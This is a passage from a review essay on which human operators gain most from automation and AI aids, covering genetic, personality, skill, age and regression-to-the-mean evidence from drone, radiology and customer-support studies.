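| Aid right 80% of the time, all trials | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| – when the advice was right | 90.8 | 90.6 |
| – when the advice was wrong | 86.5 | 75.4 |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the advice was right, but the low-activity group was 11 points more accurate when the advice was wrong. This group also decided faster on those trials, so its higher accuracy did not come from taking more time. After the block with the imperfect aid, it reported less trust in the aid.

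Both groups rarely clicked the button when the advice was right, and at about the same rate, but when it was wrong, the low-activity group clicked more than twice as often as the other group. Since nothing on the screen identified the wrong recommendations, people in the low-activity group must have suspected an error before they clicked. A general habit of checking would have led them to click more whether or not the advice was right. The pattern fits the idea that they were better at comparing the recommendation with the map.

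### Resistance to bad advice or overall benefit?

The paper's result on bias, the subject of its title, is clear, but its evidence on benefit is much weaker. Accuracy was 6.0 points higher with the imperfect aid than without an aid in the low-activity group, and 5.1 points higher in the high-activity group. The difference in benefit is only 0.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval, estimated from the spread of the scores, of about −2 to +4 points. The researchers' own test found no significant interaction between genotype and condition.

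The 11-point advantage came to only about 2.2 points overall because it applied only to the fifth of trials on which the aid was wrong. The low-activity group was also 1.4 points better without an aid. If the aid were right 95% of the time, the same advantage would come to about half a point overall. That could still matter in the job the task imitates, where a single wrong decision might kill someone.

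The benefit figures are doubtful because everyone did the conditions in the same order. Participants had done at least 120 trials, counting practice, by the time they used the imperfect aid, so some of the improvement could be due to experience. The low-activity group was more accurate with wrong advice (86.5%) than with no advice (83.9%). The distances behind the button may have helped a little, but practice is the simpler explanation. If practice did improve accuracy, the aid itself contributed less than 6 points.

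The order should not create a difference between the groups unless one of them learned faster. That is possible, because the researchers believed dopamine affects the abilities the task requires. But the groups were equally accurate when the advice was right, so a difference in learning would have to show up only when people had to work out the answer themselves. Adding some unaided trials at the end could have tested this.

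Participants had just seen 50 correct recommendations in a row when the aid started making mistakes, so some of the difference between the groups could reflect how quickly people noticed the change. The difference might be smaller among operators who knew from the start that the aid was often wrong.

### Problems with the statistics

Several of the published statistics are inconsistent. The analysis uses *F*, which compares the differences between groups or conditions with the variation among people. With two groups of 50, an *F* above about 3.94 is significant at the 5% level. Parasuraman and colleagues report an *F* of 4.1 for the effect of genotype on accuracy across all three conditions and call it non-significant, but by their own threshold it was just significant. That would mean the low-activity group was slightly better at the task in general.

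For decision time with the imperfect aid, they report an *F* of 62.7, a *p*-value of 0.01 and an effect size of 0.6. An *F* that large would give a far smaller *p*-value and an effect size of 0.39. An *F* of 6.27 would give a *p*-value of 0.01 and an effect size of 0.06, so someone probably misplaced the decimal point in both the *F* and the effect size.

Another inconsistency affects the main result. The 11-point difference between the groups when the advice was wrong has an *F* of 13.28, which implies a standard deviation of about 15 points in individual scores. The other tests of accuracy with the imperfect aid imply about 8 points. The groups therefore differed by either 0.7 or 1.4 standard deviations. The difference is highly significant in both cases, so correcting the error would not remove the finding, but the estimate of how well genotype separates people depends heavily on which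 figure is right.

The gene also looks more important in this study than it would in an ordinary group, because the researchers compared only people with genotypes at opposite extremes. By the smaller estimate, genotype accounted for 12% of the variation in accuracy when the advice was wrong. If the 100 participants were the only people at the extremes among the 795, and the gene's effect on everyone else was halfway between, genotype would account for only about 2% of the variation among all 795. In an ordinary group, the smaller estimate would probably fall between 2% and 12%, depending on how many people have each genotype.

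The paper also does not report participants' ancestry. Gene variants differ in frequency between populations, so the two groups could have differed in ancestry, and possibly also in language, schooling or experience with similar games. Matching people on age and sex would not prevent this.

### Does working memory explain the result?

Parasuraman and colleagues favour the explanation that the gene affects working memory, which in turn affects how people deal with wrong advice. They could not test this explanation because they did not have working memory scores for these 100 people. A rough calculation suggests that working memory is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

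If the gene affects accuracy only through working memory, its correlation with accuracy is its correlation with working memory multiplied by working memory's correlation with accuracy, as in the earlier example about trust. An effect that accounts for 12% of the variation in accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. Suppose working memory correlates at 0.50 with accuracy when the advice is wrong, which is generous given Leidheiser's results. Genotype would then have to correlate at about 0.70 with working memory in this sample, so the two genotype groups would differ in working memory by nearly two standard deviations.

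That would be an enormous effect for one gene. It would also be strange for two groups that differed so much in working memory to perform almost equally well without the aid, when they had to compare all the distances themselves. Either the gene affects the response to wrong advice in another way, or the study overestimated the difference between the groups.

### COMT and the record of candidate genes

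Two years later, Parasuraman's group studied a different gene, COMT, which also influences dopamine in the prefrontal cortex. People carry two copies of it, each either the Met or the Val version, and earlier research had linked Met to better executive function (control of one's thinking and actions). Parasuraman, Kidwell and colleagues (2014), in *Interactive effects of the COMT gene and training on individual differences*, had 99 adults supervise six unmanned vehicles to attack enemy aircraft and keep intruders out of a no-fly zone. People with two Met copies improved more than those with one or none over four blocks of trials at each of two workload levels.

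This study compared people's performance early and late in training, not with and without an aid, so it is not evidence that the gene affects how much people benefit from automation. It also does not replicate the DBH study, since both the gene and the outcome are different. At most, it suggests that some people learn to supervise automated vehicles faster than others, which could matter for deciding how long to train them.

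*Neuroergonomics of Skill Acquisition*, a conference paper by Parasuraman, Greenwood and colleagues that seems to report the same experiment, describes larger gains in people with the Met version than in people with the Val version. The 2014 paper's result was slightly different, because people with one copy of each version did not share the advantage. With three genotype groups, researchers can compare people with two Met copies to everyone else, compare people with two Val copies to everyone else, or test for a steady trend. Unless they choose one of these tests beforehand, they have several chances to find an effect.

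Both are candidate-gene studies, in which researchers pick a gene in advance because its biology seems relevant. Many findings from such studies of complex traits have failed to replicate in larger samples. The DBH paper mentions that recent meta-analyses had found "relatively weak and inconsistent" associations between COMT and working memory or executive function. If COMT barely predicts these general abilities, it is unlikely to strongly predict how fast people learn one task that depends on them.

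Small samples make the problem worse. Suppose a gene variant accounts for 0.5% of the variation in some ability, a correlation of about 0.07. A study of 99 people would have about an 11% chance of detecting it, and an 80% chance would require nearly 1,600 people. With 99 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be significant, so any study that did detect the effect would overestimate the correlation almost threefold.

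The DBH result is less likely to be a chance finding than this example, because its main difference was far beyond the usual significance threshold and the researchers had predicted its direction. But the difference is implausibly large for a single gene. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that others should replicate the result, preferably in larger samples, before anyone used it to select or train operators. A good replication would include people with every genotype, vary the order of the conditions and measure working memory.

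Even a successful replication might not make genetic testing useful to an employer. If the gene works through working memory, a memory test would predict performance better because it measures that ability more directly. If the gene works in some other way, the employer could still learn more by giving applicants the targeting task with an aid that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they notice its errors.

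## Workload tolerance, stress and personality

Attention control helps people do demanding work, but temperament might matter too. Some operators stay calm and accurate when busy, while others become flustered and make mistakes. Researchers have tested whether personality predicts these differences and whether it affects how people use automation.

People often use "workload" to mean three different things. Task load is what the job imposes, such as the number of displays to watch, and an experimenter can set it. Felt workload is what the operator reports, for example on NASA's six scales. Workload tolerance is how well a person maintains performance as task load rises. Two operators could report the same felt workload while only one's performance declines.

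Automation can also improve performance without making the work feel easier. Taylor, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues (2013), in *What to Automate*, found that an aid improved people's performance and reduced their worry but increased the time pressure and effort they felt. A designer who looked only at the ratings of time pressure and effort might have removed a useful aid.

### Two opposing effects on benefit

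People with low workload tolerance should have more to gain from an aid, because a heavy workload hurts their unaided performance more. But overloaded people may check the automation less, as in the 1993 complacency experiment, so people with low tolerance might also lose more when the aid is wrong.

*Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks* is a US Army Research Laboratory study of gunners who also controlled a robot. The researchers similarly expected an aid that pointed out targets to help people with poor spatial ability the most, and thought that complacency might be worse among people with poor attention control.

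As with working memory, which effect is larger depends on the aid's reliability, *r*. Suppose that two operators are equally accurate when the aid is right. Under a heavy load, the less tolerant one is less accurate by Δ*U* without the aid and by Δ*w* when the aid is wrong. The less tolerant operator benefits more as long as

1 − *r* < Δ*U* / Δ*w*

If Δ*U* is 0.10 and Δ*w* is 0.40, the less tolerant operator benefits more whenever the aid is wrong less than 25% of the time. With a 95% reliable aid, this operator gains 8 percentage points more than the other. With a 75% reliable aid, the two gain the same amount.

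### The first study of the five traits

Szalma and Taylor (2011), in *Individual Differences in Response to Automation*, tested aids with these same two levels of reliability, 75% and 95%. They had 161 students look for threats in a simulation of an uncrewed ground vehicle, with either two or four displays to monitor. The researchers also examined whether the automation was well matched to changes in demand.

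They measured the five broad traits that many psychologists use to describe personality. Neuroticism is a tendency towards negative emotions such as anxiety. Extraverted people are sociable and assertive, agreeable people are cooperative, and conscientious people are organised and self-disciplined. Openness covers curiosity and a liking for novelty.

Task load had the strongest effect on the results. The automation's reliability and its match to demand affected workload and stress only in combination with personality. Neurotic students generally reported more workload and stress, and performed worse in some conditions. The other four traits were generally associated with less workload and stress, but most of these relationships depended on task load or the automation.

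Some relationships for extraversion and agreeableness changed direction. Depending on the condition, these traits were associated with either more or less worry, frustration and avoidant coping, which means mentally withdrawing from a stressful task.

Wohleber and colleagues (2019) report in *Vigilance and Automation Dependence in Operation of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Systems* that conscientiousness was also related to accuracy in the 2011 results, though the relationship varied between conditions. They add that neuroticism was the only trait that predicted how often students agreed with the automation.

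All of the students had automation, so the experiment could not show who performed better with it than without it. The results do suggest that the same automation can be more stressful for some people than for others. An employer might care about that even if performance is the same, because stressed operators may be more likely to quit.

### Four drones and too much to do

Lin (2017), in *The Impact of Automation and Stress on Human Performance in UAV Operation*, had 101 students supervise four simulated drones for an hour. The two main tasks were counting the green diamonds among other symbols on an image and judging whether the automation had correctly marked the enemy tanks in a blurred picture. Enemy and friendly tanks differed only slightly in width and barrel length. In both tasks, an aid recommended an answer and was right 80% of the time.

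Lin varied the load by adding side tasks, such as comparing digits and answering radio calls. Students had about six tasks a minute under the light load and 14 under the heavy one. Their average workload rating was 46 out of 100 under the light load and 57 under the heavy one. Accuracy on the two main tasks fell from 81% to 77%, and the average number of items they never opened rose from 3.9 to 8.4 per task.

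The students followed the aid's tank recommendations 75% of the time under the light load and 70% under the heavy load, although busy people might be expected to save effort by following a fairly good aid. Part of this drop may come from how Lin measured it. Half of the students had to approve each recommendation, and for them an item that timed out counted as not following the aid. More items went unopened under the heavy load.

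More conscientious students followed the aid less under the heavy load. The correlations were −0.35 for counting diamonds and −0.37 for judging tanks, but both were close to zero under the light load. In *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation*, a journal article on the same 101 students, Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2019) suggest that conscientious people were "taking charge personally".

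The evidence that conscientious students performed worse is weak. Under the heavy load, conscientiousness correlated with accuracy at −0.21 for the tanks and −0.16 for the diamonds, and neither correlation was significant. With about 48 people in this condition, the 95% confidence interval for the tank correlation runs from about −0.47 to +0.08. Conscientious students also left fewer tank pictures unopened (*r* = −0.29).

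The effects were modest in practice. Under the heavy load, a student who scored one standard deviation higher on conscientiousness followed about three fewer of every 100 tank recommendations, but also left about two fewer pictures unopened during the hour. Whether this is a good trade depends on how serious a wrong decision is compared with an unopened picture.

The two results may also be connected. The other half of the students had a version that carried out its own recommendation if they did not act in time. Lin's formula had no separate category for those cases, so it presumably counted them as following the aid. If so, a conscientious student who opened more pictures would have been counted as following the aid less often partly because they left fewer decisions to it.

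### Why diligence can backfire

Conscientiousness often helps people watch for things. *Conscientiousness Protects Visual Search Performance from the Impact of Fatigue* cites earlier findings that conscientious people are better at visual search. *The impact of personality traits on automation complacency in human-machine collaborative systems* reports a study of 48 people using an open-source version of the NASA task battery. Participants low in conscientiousness were more likely to be complacent, as were those low in agreeableness or high in openness.

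In a monitoring task, an operator who looks more often catches more failures, as long as the other tasks don't suffer too much. When judging the tanks, the students instead had to choose between the aid's answer and their own. Overriding the aid corrected its wrong answers but also replaced its right answers with wrong ones.

Suppose an operator judges each picture and overrides the aid whenever they disagree. If the operator's unaided accuracy is *U* and their errors are unrelated to the aid's, the share of overrides that are correct is

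(1 − *r*)·*U* / [(1 − *r*)·*U* + *r*·(1 − *U*)]

More than half of overrides are correct only if *U* is greater than *r*. With an 80% reliable aid, an operator who is right 85% of the time when unhurried makes the correct choice in 59% of overrides. If a heavy load reduces the same operator's accuracy to 70%, only 37% of overrides are correct, so the same habit of checking does more harm than good.

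Lin's students seem to have been in this position with the tanks. Approving every recommendation in time would have made them right in 80% of cases, but they averaged about 76%. They averaged 82% on the diamonds, which were easier to judge. Some of the shortfall on the tanks was probably due to pictures they didn't open, but their own judgement evidently added little.

At the rate in the example, three extra overrides in every 100 cases would lower accuracy by less than one percentage point. So even if conscientious people override the aid too often when busy, the drop in accuracy may be too small to detect in a study of 101 people.

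### Distress and coping

In the drone study, personality predicted how students felt before the task better than how they felt afterwards. Neuroticism correlated with distress at 0.49 before the task and 0.21 after it. Neurotic people may dread a difficult task more than they suffer from it, though the correlation may also have weakened because the task upset some of the calmer students.

Students who reported more distress afterwards had been less accurate on the tanks (*r* = −0.39). Distress beforehand was a much weaker predictor (*r* = −0.17, not significant), so doing badly probably distressed some students. Worry beforehand did predict lower accuracy on both tasks (*r* = −0.23 and −0.22).

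Coping style might explain why equally stressed people perform differently. People can respond to a heavy load by trying harder, attending to their own feelings, or giving up on part of the task. Lin cites earlier work in which neurotic people tended towards emotion-focused and avoidant coping, while agreeable people used less avoidance. In *Individuation*, Hancock, Hancock and Warm (2009) describe research on tasks that demand more than people can do, from which Matthews and Campbell concluded that personality and task engagement are critical to how people respond.

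An operator who copes by avoidance might leave items unopened, let the automation decide, or stop paying attention to its advice. The first two could look like complacency and the third like distrust. But Lin did not measure coping, so avoidance is only a possible explanation of what the students did.

### Boredom

Too little work can also be a problem, particularly for operators who mostly supervise automation. Wohleber and colleagues used the same simulator but gave 131 students only about two tasks a minute for two hours. The aid was right 60% of the time for about half of them and 87% for the rest. The students' engagement with the task fell by about 1.3 standard deviations.

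Extraverted students were slightly less engaged by the end (*r* = −0.19). Wohleber and colleagues note that extraversion is related to boredom proneness, which could explain this, but they did not measure boredom proneness. None of the five traits predicted, more often than one would expect by chance, students' accuracy, how often they followed the aid, or how many items they left unopened. The researchers concluded that their findings did not support selecting operators by personality.

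In the 2001 experiment by Prinzel, DeVries and colleagues, students prone to boredom scored higher on complacency potential, but that alone does not show that they monitored the automation less. There is little reason yet to think that boredom proneness predicts who benefits from an aid.

### Video games

Action games require people to watch several parts of a screen and decide quickly what matters most, so they might prepare someone for supervising drones. In Lin's study, students who rated themselves as more expert at action games judged the tanks more accurately (*r* = 0.37), left fewer pictures unopened (*r* = −0.29) and followed the aid more (*r* = 0.33). Gaming expertise did not predict performance on the easier diamond task. Men judged the tanks more accurately than women (80% against 73%), but the difference was no longer significant once Lin controlled for gaming experience.

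The correlation with following the aid does not necessarily mean that gamers trusted it more. If people judged each picture without the aid, someone who was right 70% of the time would agree with an 80% reliable aid in 62% of cases, while someone right 90% of the time would agree in 74%. More accurate people would therefore appear to follow a good aid more often even if they ignored it.

Another result is harder to explain this way. Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2016), in *Automation Reliability And Other Contextual Factors In Multi-Uav Operator Selection*, found that people with more gaming expertise were less stressed and relied less on a low-reliability aid. Perhaps they are better at noticing when an aid is poor.

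However, the main result did not hold up in Wohleber and colleagues' larger sample. Gender and self-rated expertise at shooting games together had a correlation of only 0.04 with accuracy on the tanks in the second hour. The lighter load could explain the discrepancy, but Lin had found that load did not change the relationship between gaming and performance. Even if gamers do perform better, that may be because people with good attention are more likely to take up action games, in which case training operators on games would not help.

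### Szalma's case for designing around differences

Researchers who find that a trait matters often suggest using it to choose operators. Szalma (2009), in *Individual differences in human-technology interaction*, argues that designers should use such traits too. Engineers describe displays and controls in great detail but usually treat the operator as an average person, and experimenters treat the variation between people as error. Szalma wants designers to describe the operator as carefully as they describe the display, and to include motivation, emotion and personality as well as ability.

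Szalma draws partly on self-determination theory, which holds that everyone needs to feel autonomous, competent and connected to others. Whether a system supports these needs depends partly on how a person interprets it. One operator may find feedback informative, while another finds the same feedback controlling.

This could matter for the conscientious students in the drone study. If they overrode the aid because they felt responsible for the decision, a more insistent recommendation might only annoy them. They might do better if they could set the aid's rules in advance, or if it showed them how often their overrides had been right. The drone study didn't test these possibilities, but knowing why a person overrides an aid could be more useful to a designer than knowing their personality score.

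Szalma and Taylor likewise proposed using operators' characteristics to decide which functions to automate, in what form and to what level. *Calibrating adaptable automation to individuals* (2018) suggests allocating tasks according to a person's traits, expected errors, behaviour and preferences. Behaviour and preferences have the advantage that a system can observe or ask about them directly.

### Small samples and changing signs

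To put this into practice, designers would need to know which traits matter with which automation, and the evidence is too weak to show this. Testing five traits against the six NASA workload scales gives 30 possible relationships. Testing whether each also changes with the aid's reliability, the load, or the combination of the two brings the total to 120 effects. With the usual 5% threshold and no correction for multiple tests, about six would be significant by chance even if personality had no effect.

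In the drone study, Lin tested 30 correlations between personality and performance under each load. Six were significant under the heavy load, against one or two expected by chance, and none were significant under the light load. Wohleber and colleagues also found no effects with a light load. But several of Lin's measures overlap, so the six results are not independent. Another heavy-load experiment would be a much better test than further analysis of the same students.

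Dividing a sample into smaller groups can also produce apparent effects. The 2016 drone paper reports that the relationships between personality and performance varied with the aid's reliability and with gender. It probably used the same students as Wohleber and colleagues, who found no more significant correlations than chance would produce.

A relationship that changes direction between tasks may reflect a real difference between them, as with the overrides, or it may be noise. If each of Szalma and Taylor's students did only one combination of reliability and load, each group had about 40 people. Suppose a trait's true correlation with worry was 0.10 in all four groups. The chance that at least one group would show a negative correlation would still be about 72%. Researchers therefore have to test whether the correlations differ significantly from each other, rather than only compare their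 signs.

In the drone study, neuroticism's correlation with accuracy on the tanks was −0.24 under the light load and +0.18 under the heavy load. Neither correlation is significant, but the difference between them is borderline significant. Its direction is the opposite of what one would expect if neurotic people tolerated a heavy load less well.

The personality questionnaires were also very short. Both Lin and Wohleber and colleagues asked students to rate how well 40 adjectives described them, only eight for each trait. Eight adjectives can give a reasonable overall score for a broad trait but cannot easily separate its parts. Conscientiousness, for example, includes both dutifulness and ambition, and a dutiful operator might follow the recommended procedure while an ambitious one takes over.

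Measurement error also makes real effects harder to detect. Suppose a trait truly correlates with performance at 0.30, but the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.80 and the performance score has a reliability of 0.60. The expected correlation falls to 0.30 × √(0.80 × 0.60), or about 0.21. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, a researcher would need about 180 people instead of 85.

Pooling many studies would reduce random error, but if conscientiousness helps with monitoring and hurts when people override a good aid, the average correlation could be close to zero even though the trait matters in both cases.

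## Skill, experience and age: who gains most?

Skill should matter more directly than personality, because the definition of benefit includes an operator's unaided performance. Employers also often measure skill already. But there are two plausible, conflicting predictions about how skill affects benefit.

### Two opposed predictions

Less skilled people might gain the most because they have the most room to improve. Someone who is right 60% of the time can gain up to 40 percentage points from an aid, while someone who is right 95% of the time can gain at most five. But skilled people might gain the most because they can tell when the aid is wrong and ignore it.

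The benefit formula shows when each prediction holds. Suppose an expert and a novice both follow the aid whenever it is right, but the expert is more accurate by Δ*U* without the aid and by Δ*w* when the aid is wrong. With an aid of reliability *r*, the expert gains more only if

(1 − *r*)·Δ*w* > Δ*U*

The expert cannot gain more than the novice if Δ*U*, the expert's unaided advantage, is larger than the aid's error rate, because Δ*w* cannot be greater than 1. With a 95% reliable aid, an expert who is 10 points better than the novice unaided will gain less, even if the expert catches every error and the novice catches none. With a 70% reliable aid, the same expert gains more if they are over 33 points better than the novice at dealing with wrong advice.

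Experts may gain more than novices from an aid if skill affects how well people use correct advice. Anyone can follow an instruction to turn left, but a suggested reply to an angry customer may need editing. Suppose the expert makes good use of 98% of correct suggestions and the novice only 80%. If the aid is right 95% of the time, this difference adds about 17 points to the expert's accuracy relative to the novice's, so an expert who was 10 points more accurate without the aid still gains more from it. We would therefore expect novices to gain most from reliable aids that give finished answers, and experts to gain most from aids that are often wrong or whose advice takes skill to apply.

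### Trust against self-confidence

Skill can also affect whether people use an aid at all, because skilled people tend to have more confidence in their own work. Lee's (1992) dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, examined how trust and self-confidence together affect the use of automation. Lee and Moray (1994) found that operators of a simulated plant generally used automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their own manual control, and otherwise worked by hand. This helps explain why trust alone is a weak predictor of use.

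Comparing trust with self-confidence works well if both are accurate. Suppose a person knows the aid's reliability, *r*, and either leaves a case entirely to the aid or decides it alone. They should use the aid if *r* is greater than their unaided accuracy, *U*, but they actually compare *r* with their estimate of *U*. The table shows three invented people with an 80% reliable aid.

| Real accuracy | Believed accuracy | Choice | Loss from the choice |
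|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | Uses the aid | None |
| 70% | 85% | Works alone | 10 points |
| 90% | 75% | Uses the aid | 10 points |

The first two people are equally overconfident, but only the second loses accuracy because of it. People choose wrongly only when the aid's reliability lies between their real accuracy and the accuracy they believe they have, so the loss cannot exceed the misjudgement. Overconfidence is therefore most likely to harm people who are slightly less accurate than the aid, and underconfidence those who are slightly more accurate.

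An expert who was right to ignore an earlier version of an aid may never try the improved one for long enough to learn that it now performs better than they do. Even people who know that an aid is better may not rely on it. In the camouflage experiment, most students still relied on their own answers after learning that the detector was far better. Either they still trusted themselves more, or they cared about something else, such as being responsible for the result.

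### Pilots and air traffic controllers

If experts are good at noticing when automation is wrong, they should be less prone to complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review covers research in which pilots with about 440 hours of flight experience monitored automation while doing other tasks. The pilots caught more of the automation's failures than non-pilots did, but they were still complacent.

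The pilots' advantage does not show that they gain more from automation, because they are probably also better at watching gauges without it. The pilots were also not very experienced, having flown about a fifth of the hours of the Army aviators in the study of trust and automation use.

Metzger and Parasuraman tested experienced air traffic controllers in the 2005 study that also tracked eye movements. The controllers missed a conflict more often when they had an aid that failed to detect it than when they had no aid, so *w* was lower than *U* in the benefit formula.

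The aid could still be worth having overall if it were very reliable. Suppose it raises an expert's accuracy by 3 points when it is right, because the expert has little room to improve, and lowers it by 30 points when it is wrong. The expert then benefits only if the aid is right more than ten times for every error, a reliability above about 91%.

Expertise probably offers limited protection because it helps people interpret what they see but doesn't help them remember to look. A controller who can recognise a conflict at a glance has no advantage over a novice if neither is looking at it.

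### Age

Older operators often have more experience but may work more slowly. In experiments in the 1990s, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and colleagues compared how younger and older adults monitored automation. Age differences appeared mainly when workload was very high.

Time pressure could explain this. Suppose a younger person needs 8 seconds to check all the displays and an older person needs 12. If they have 20 seconds, both finish, but if they have only 10, the older person has to skip something. A difference in speed can therefore affect performance under a heavy workload even if it has no visible effect under an ordinary one. This explanation would also fit Leidheiser's targeting experiment, in which older adults had twice as long as the students and were just as accurate when the aid was wrong.

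As with low workload tolerance, monitoring less well when busy does not necessarily mean benefiting less, because unaided performance presumably suffers too.

These findings are also hard to apply to older workers. Leidheiser's older adults, for example, did not do the task for a living. A 55-year-old controller may be slower than a 25-year-old colleague but know much better where conflicts tend to develop, and an experiment with a task that is new to everyone removes that advantage.

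### Customer support

AI assistants have let researchers study far more people doing their real jobs. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company. The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies that agents could use, edit or ignore. Because GPT-3 dates from 2020, the size of the gains is now mostly of historical interest, but the study remains one of the most detailed on who gained.

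Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that customer-support agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average with an AI assistant. They ranked the agents by speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before the assistant was introduced. The bottom fifth resolved 36% more issues per hour with it. The top fifth did not become significantly more productive, and their resolution rates and customer satisfaction fell slightly.

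Experience had a similar effect. Agents with less than a month in the job gained about 0.7 resolutions per hour, while those with more than a year gained nothing. New agents who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 resolutions per hour after two months, and agents without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the assistant spread the best agents' methods to others, so the best agents had little to learn from it. But this does not explain why the quality of the best agents' work fell. They followed suggestions about as often as everyone else, and increased their use just as fast over the following months. The suggestions may have distracted them, or been easier to use than thinking of something better. The best agents do not seem to have noticed that the suggestions were making their work slightly worse.

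The assistant also improved agents' unaided work. When a software fault interrupted it, they remained more productive than before they got it, especially those who had followed its advice closely. If a novice learns the job from an aid, *U* rises along with *A*, so the difference between them understates how much the aid has helped.

### Regression to the mean

Anyone who sorts workers by past performance has to account for regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. An agent may be in the bottom fifth because they are unskilled, or because they had a run of difficult customers. In the next period their luck will probably be closer to average, so the bottom group will improve and the top group will get worse even if nothing else changes.

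The expected change depends on the measurement reliability of the score, *ρ*, which is the share of the variation between people that reflects real differences rather than chance. Someone who first scores *d* points below the average should, without any help, improve by about

(1 − *ρ*)·*d*

Suppose a group of people each judge 50 cases. They are right 80% of the time on average, and their true abilities have a standard deviation of 8 points. Chance adds variation with a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, so the reliability of the scores is about 0.67. Someone who scored 65% would be expected to score about 70% on the next 50 cases, and someone who scored 95% would be expected to score about 90%. If a researcher gave both of them an aid that had no effect before the second test, it would seem to help the weak performer and harm the strong one by about five points each.

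The mistake is especially easy to make in studies of benefit, because benefit is calculated partly from the unaided score. If bad luck lowers a person's unaided score, they look less skilled and their benefit looks larger.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues took some precautions against regression to the mean. They averaged each agent's ranking over three months, which reduces the role of luck, and they plotted the productivity of low-, medium- and high-skill agents before and after the assistant arrived. Productivity rose in all three groups. If regression to the mean had been the main cause of their results, the best agents should have become less productive.

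This is reassuring but not decisive, because a general improvement could have hidden some regression among the best agents. The results for experience are more convincing, since a bad month can move a good agent into the bottom fifth but doesn't change how long they have been in the job.

### Radiologists

An experiment with 140 radiologists shows how misleading regression to the mean can be. The radiologists examined chest X-rays, some with AI predictions and some without, and estimated the probability of each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung. The researchers measured error as the distance between a radiologist's estimate and the true probability on a 0–100 scale, and benefit as the reduction in error with AI. The benefit ranged from −1.3 to +1.4 points across radiologists, whose unaided errors averaged between about 6 and 14 points.

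When the researchers used the same X-rays to measure both skill and benefit, the weaker radiologists seemed to benefit more. Each extra point of unaided error was associated with about 0.3 points of extra benefit, a highly significant relationship. When they measured skill on one set of X-rays and benefit on another, a method called split sampling, the relationship was no longer significant.

Experience did not predict benefit either. The researchers combined years of experience, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools to predict which radiologists would gain more. Those predicted to gain more had an average benefit of 0.07 points, and the others 0.09. After a correction for measurement error, the half of the radiologists who actually gained most had an average benefit 0.83 points higher than the other half.

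The average for each predicted group is uncertain by about 0.32 points, so the true difference between the two groups could be as large as 0.4 or 0.5 points. Experience might therefore explain a moderate part of the variation in benefit, but probably not most of it.

The AI's accuracy mattered much more. When its prediction was within 20 points of the truth, the radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by about 17 points. Predictions were this far off in a tiny fraction of cases, but the increase suggests that radiologists often failed to recognise even very bad predictions.

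Skill still helped predict who would do best with AI. Radiologists who were more accurate without it were generally more accurate with it, as in the datasets that Berger and colleagues compared.

### When the best workers get worse

Researchers can also deal with regression to the mean by giving the aid to a random half of the workers. Luck changes for the other half too, so researchers can compare aided and unaided workers who started at the same level.

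Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, did this with 5,940 customer service agents at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. About half got an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and proposed a solution at the start of a chat. Ni and colleagues divided agents into fifths by their customer ratings from before the experiment. The table shows the estimated effect of having access to the assistant, whether or not an agent used it.

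| Agents' earlier ratings | Time to identify the problem | Customer rating (1 to 5) | Share of dissatisfied customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | −6.6% | +0.81 | −21.5 points |
| Second fifth | −11.0% | +0.19 | −5.1 points |
| Middle fifth | −11.5% | +0.08 | −2.1 points |
| Fourth fifth | −7.4% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Highest fifth | −4.0% | −0.28 | +7.0 points |

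The assistant helped everyone identify problems faster, but the best agents' ratings fell. Random assignment protects against regression to the mean only if the analysis compares agents within the same fifth. If the analysis assumed that everyone's ratings would have changed by the same amount without the assistant, luck alone could produce a pattern like the one in the ratings column.

Two other results make luck a less likely explanation. Customers of the best agents were slightly more likely (by 0.9 percentage points) to come back with the same problem within three days, and Ni and colleagues had not used this measure to sort the agents. They also report that their results held when they sorted agents by other measures, such as speed.

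The best agents used the assistant in about 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the lowest fifth. In a survey, they were also more sceptical of its suggestions, so they did not simply trust it too much. This fits Lee and Moray's finding, since people with good reason to be confident in their own work used the aid less.

The best agents were no better than the lowest fifth at telling good suggestions from bad ones. They adopted 19.7% of suggestions whose diagnosis matched the one recorded at the end of the chat, and 15.5% of those that did not match. For the lowest fifth, the figures were 40.4% and 37.0%. The best agents simply rejected more suggestions of both kinds. This is evidence against the idea that skilled people gain more because they can tell when the aid is wrong. However, the recorded diagnosis is an imperfect test of whether a suggestion was right, because the agents chose it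 themselves.

Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted the best agents' routines. Agents handled between two and three chats at once, and using the assistant made the best agents spend more time away from each chat and answer 8.6% more slowly. This may partly explain their lower ratings, but the effect seems too small to be the whole explanation. Ni and colleagues estimate that going from never using the assistant to using it in every chat would lower the best agents' ratings by about 1.5 points, which is a lot for slightly slower replies.

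Studies of other kinds of work also tend to find that AI narrows gaps. In a randomised experiment, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that AI assistance closed 75% of the performance gap between people with less and more education. Regression to the mean cannot explain this, because a person's education does not depend on their luck on a test.

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar result in medicine, where AI systems that write clinical notes save time mainly for doctors who were slow at writing them. Regression to the mean could explain part of this result, since a doctor may have been slow during the baseline period only because of a few complicated patients.

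However, AI does not always narrow gaps. Antonio Roldan's 2024 paper on a university debating competition is titled *When GenAI Increases Inequality*. Debaters have to decide which arguments to use and how to answer their opponents, so they may need skill to apply correct advice. People may also differ in what *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) calls "AI Interaction Competence", which need not match their skill at the job.

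### Experienced programmers

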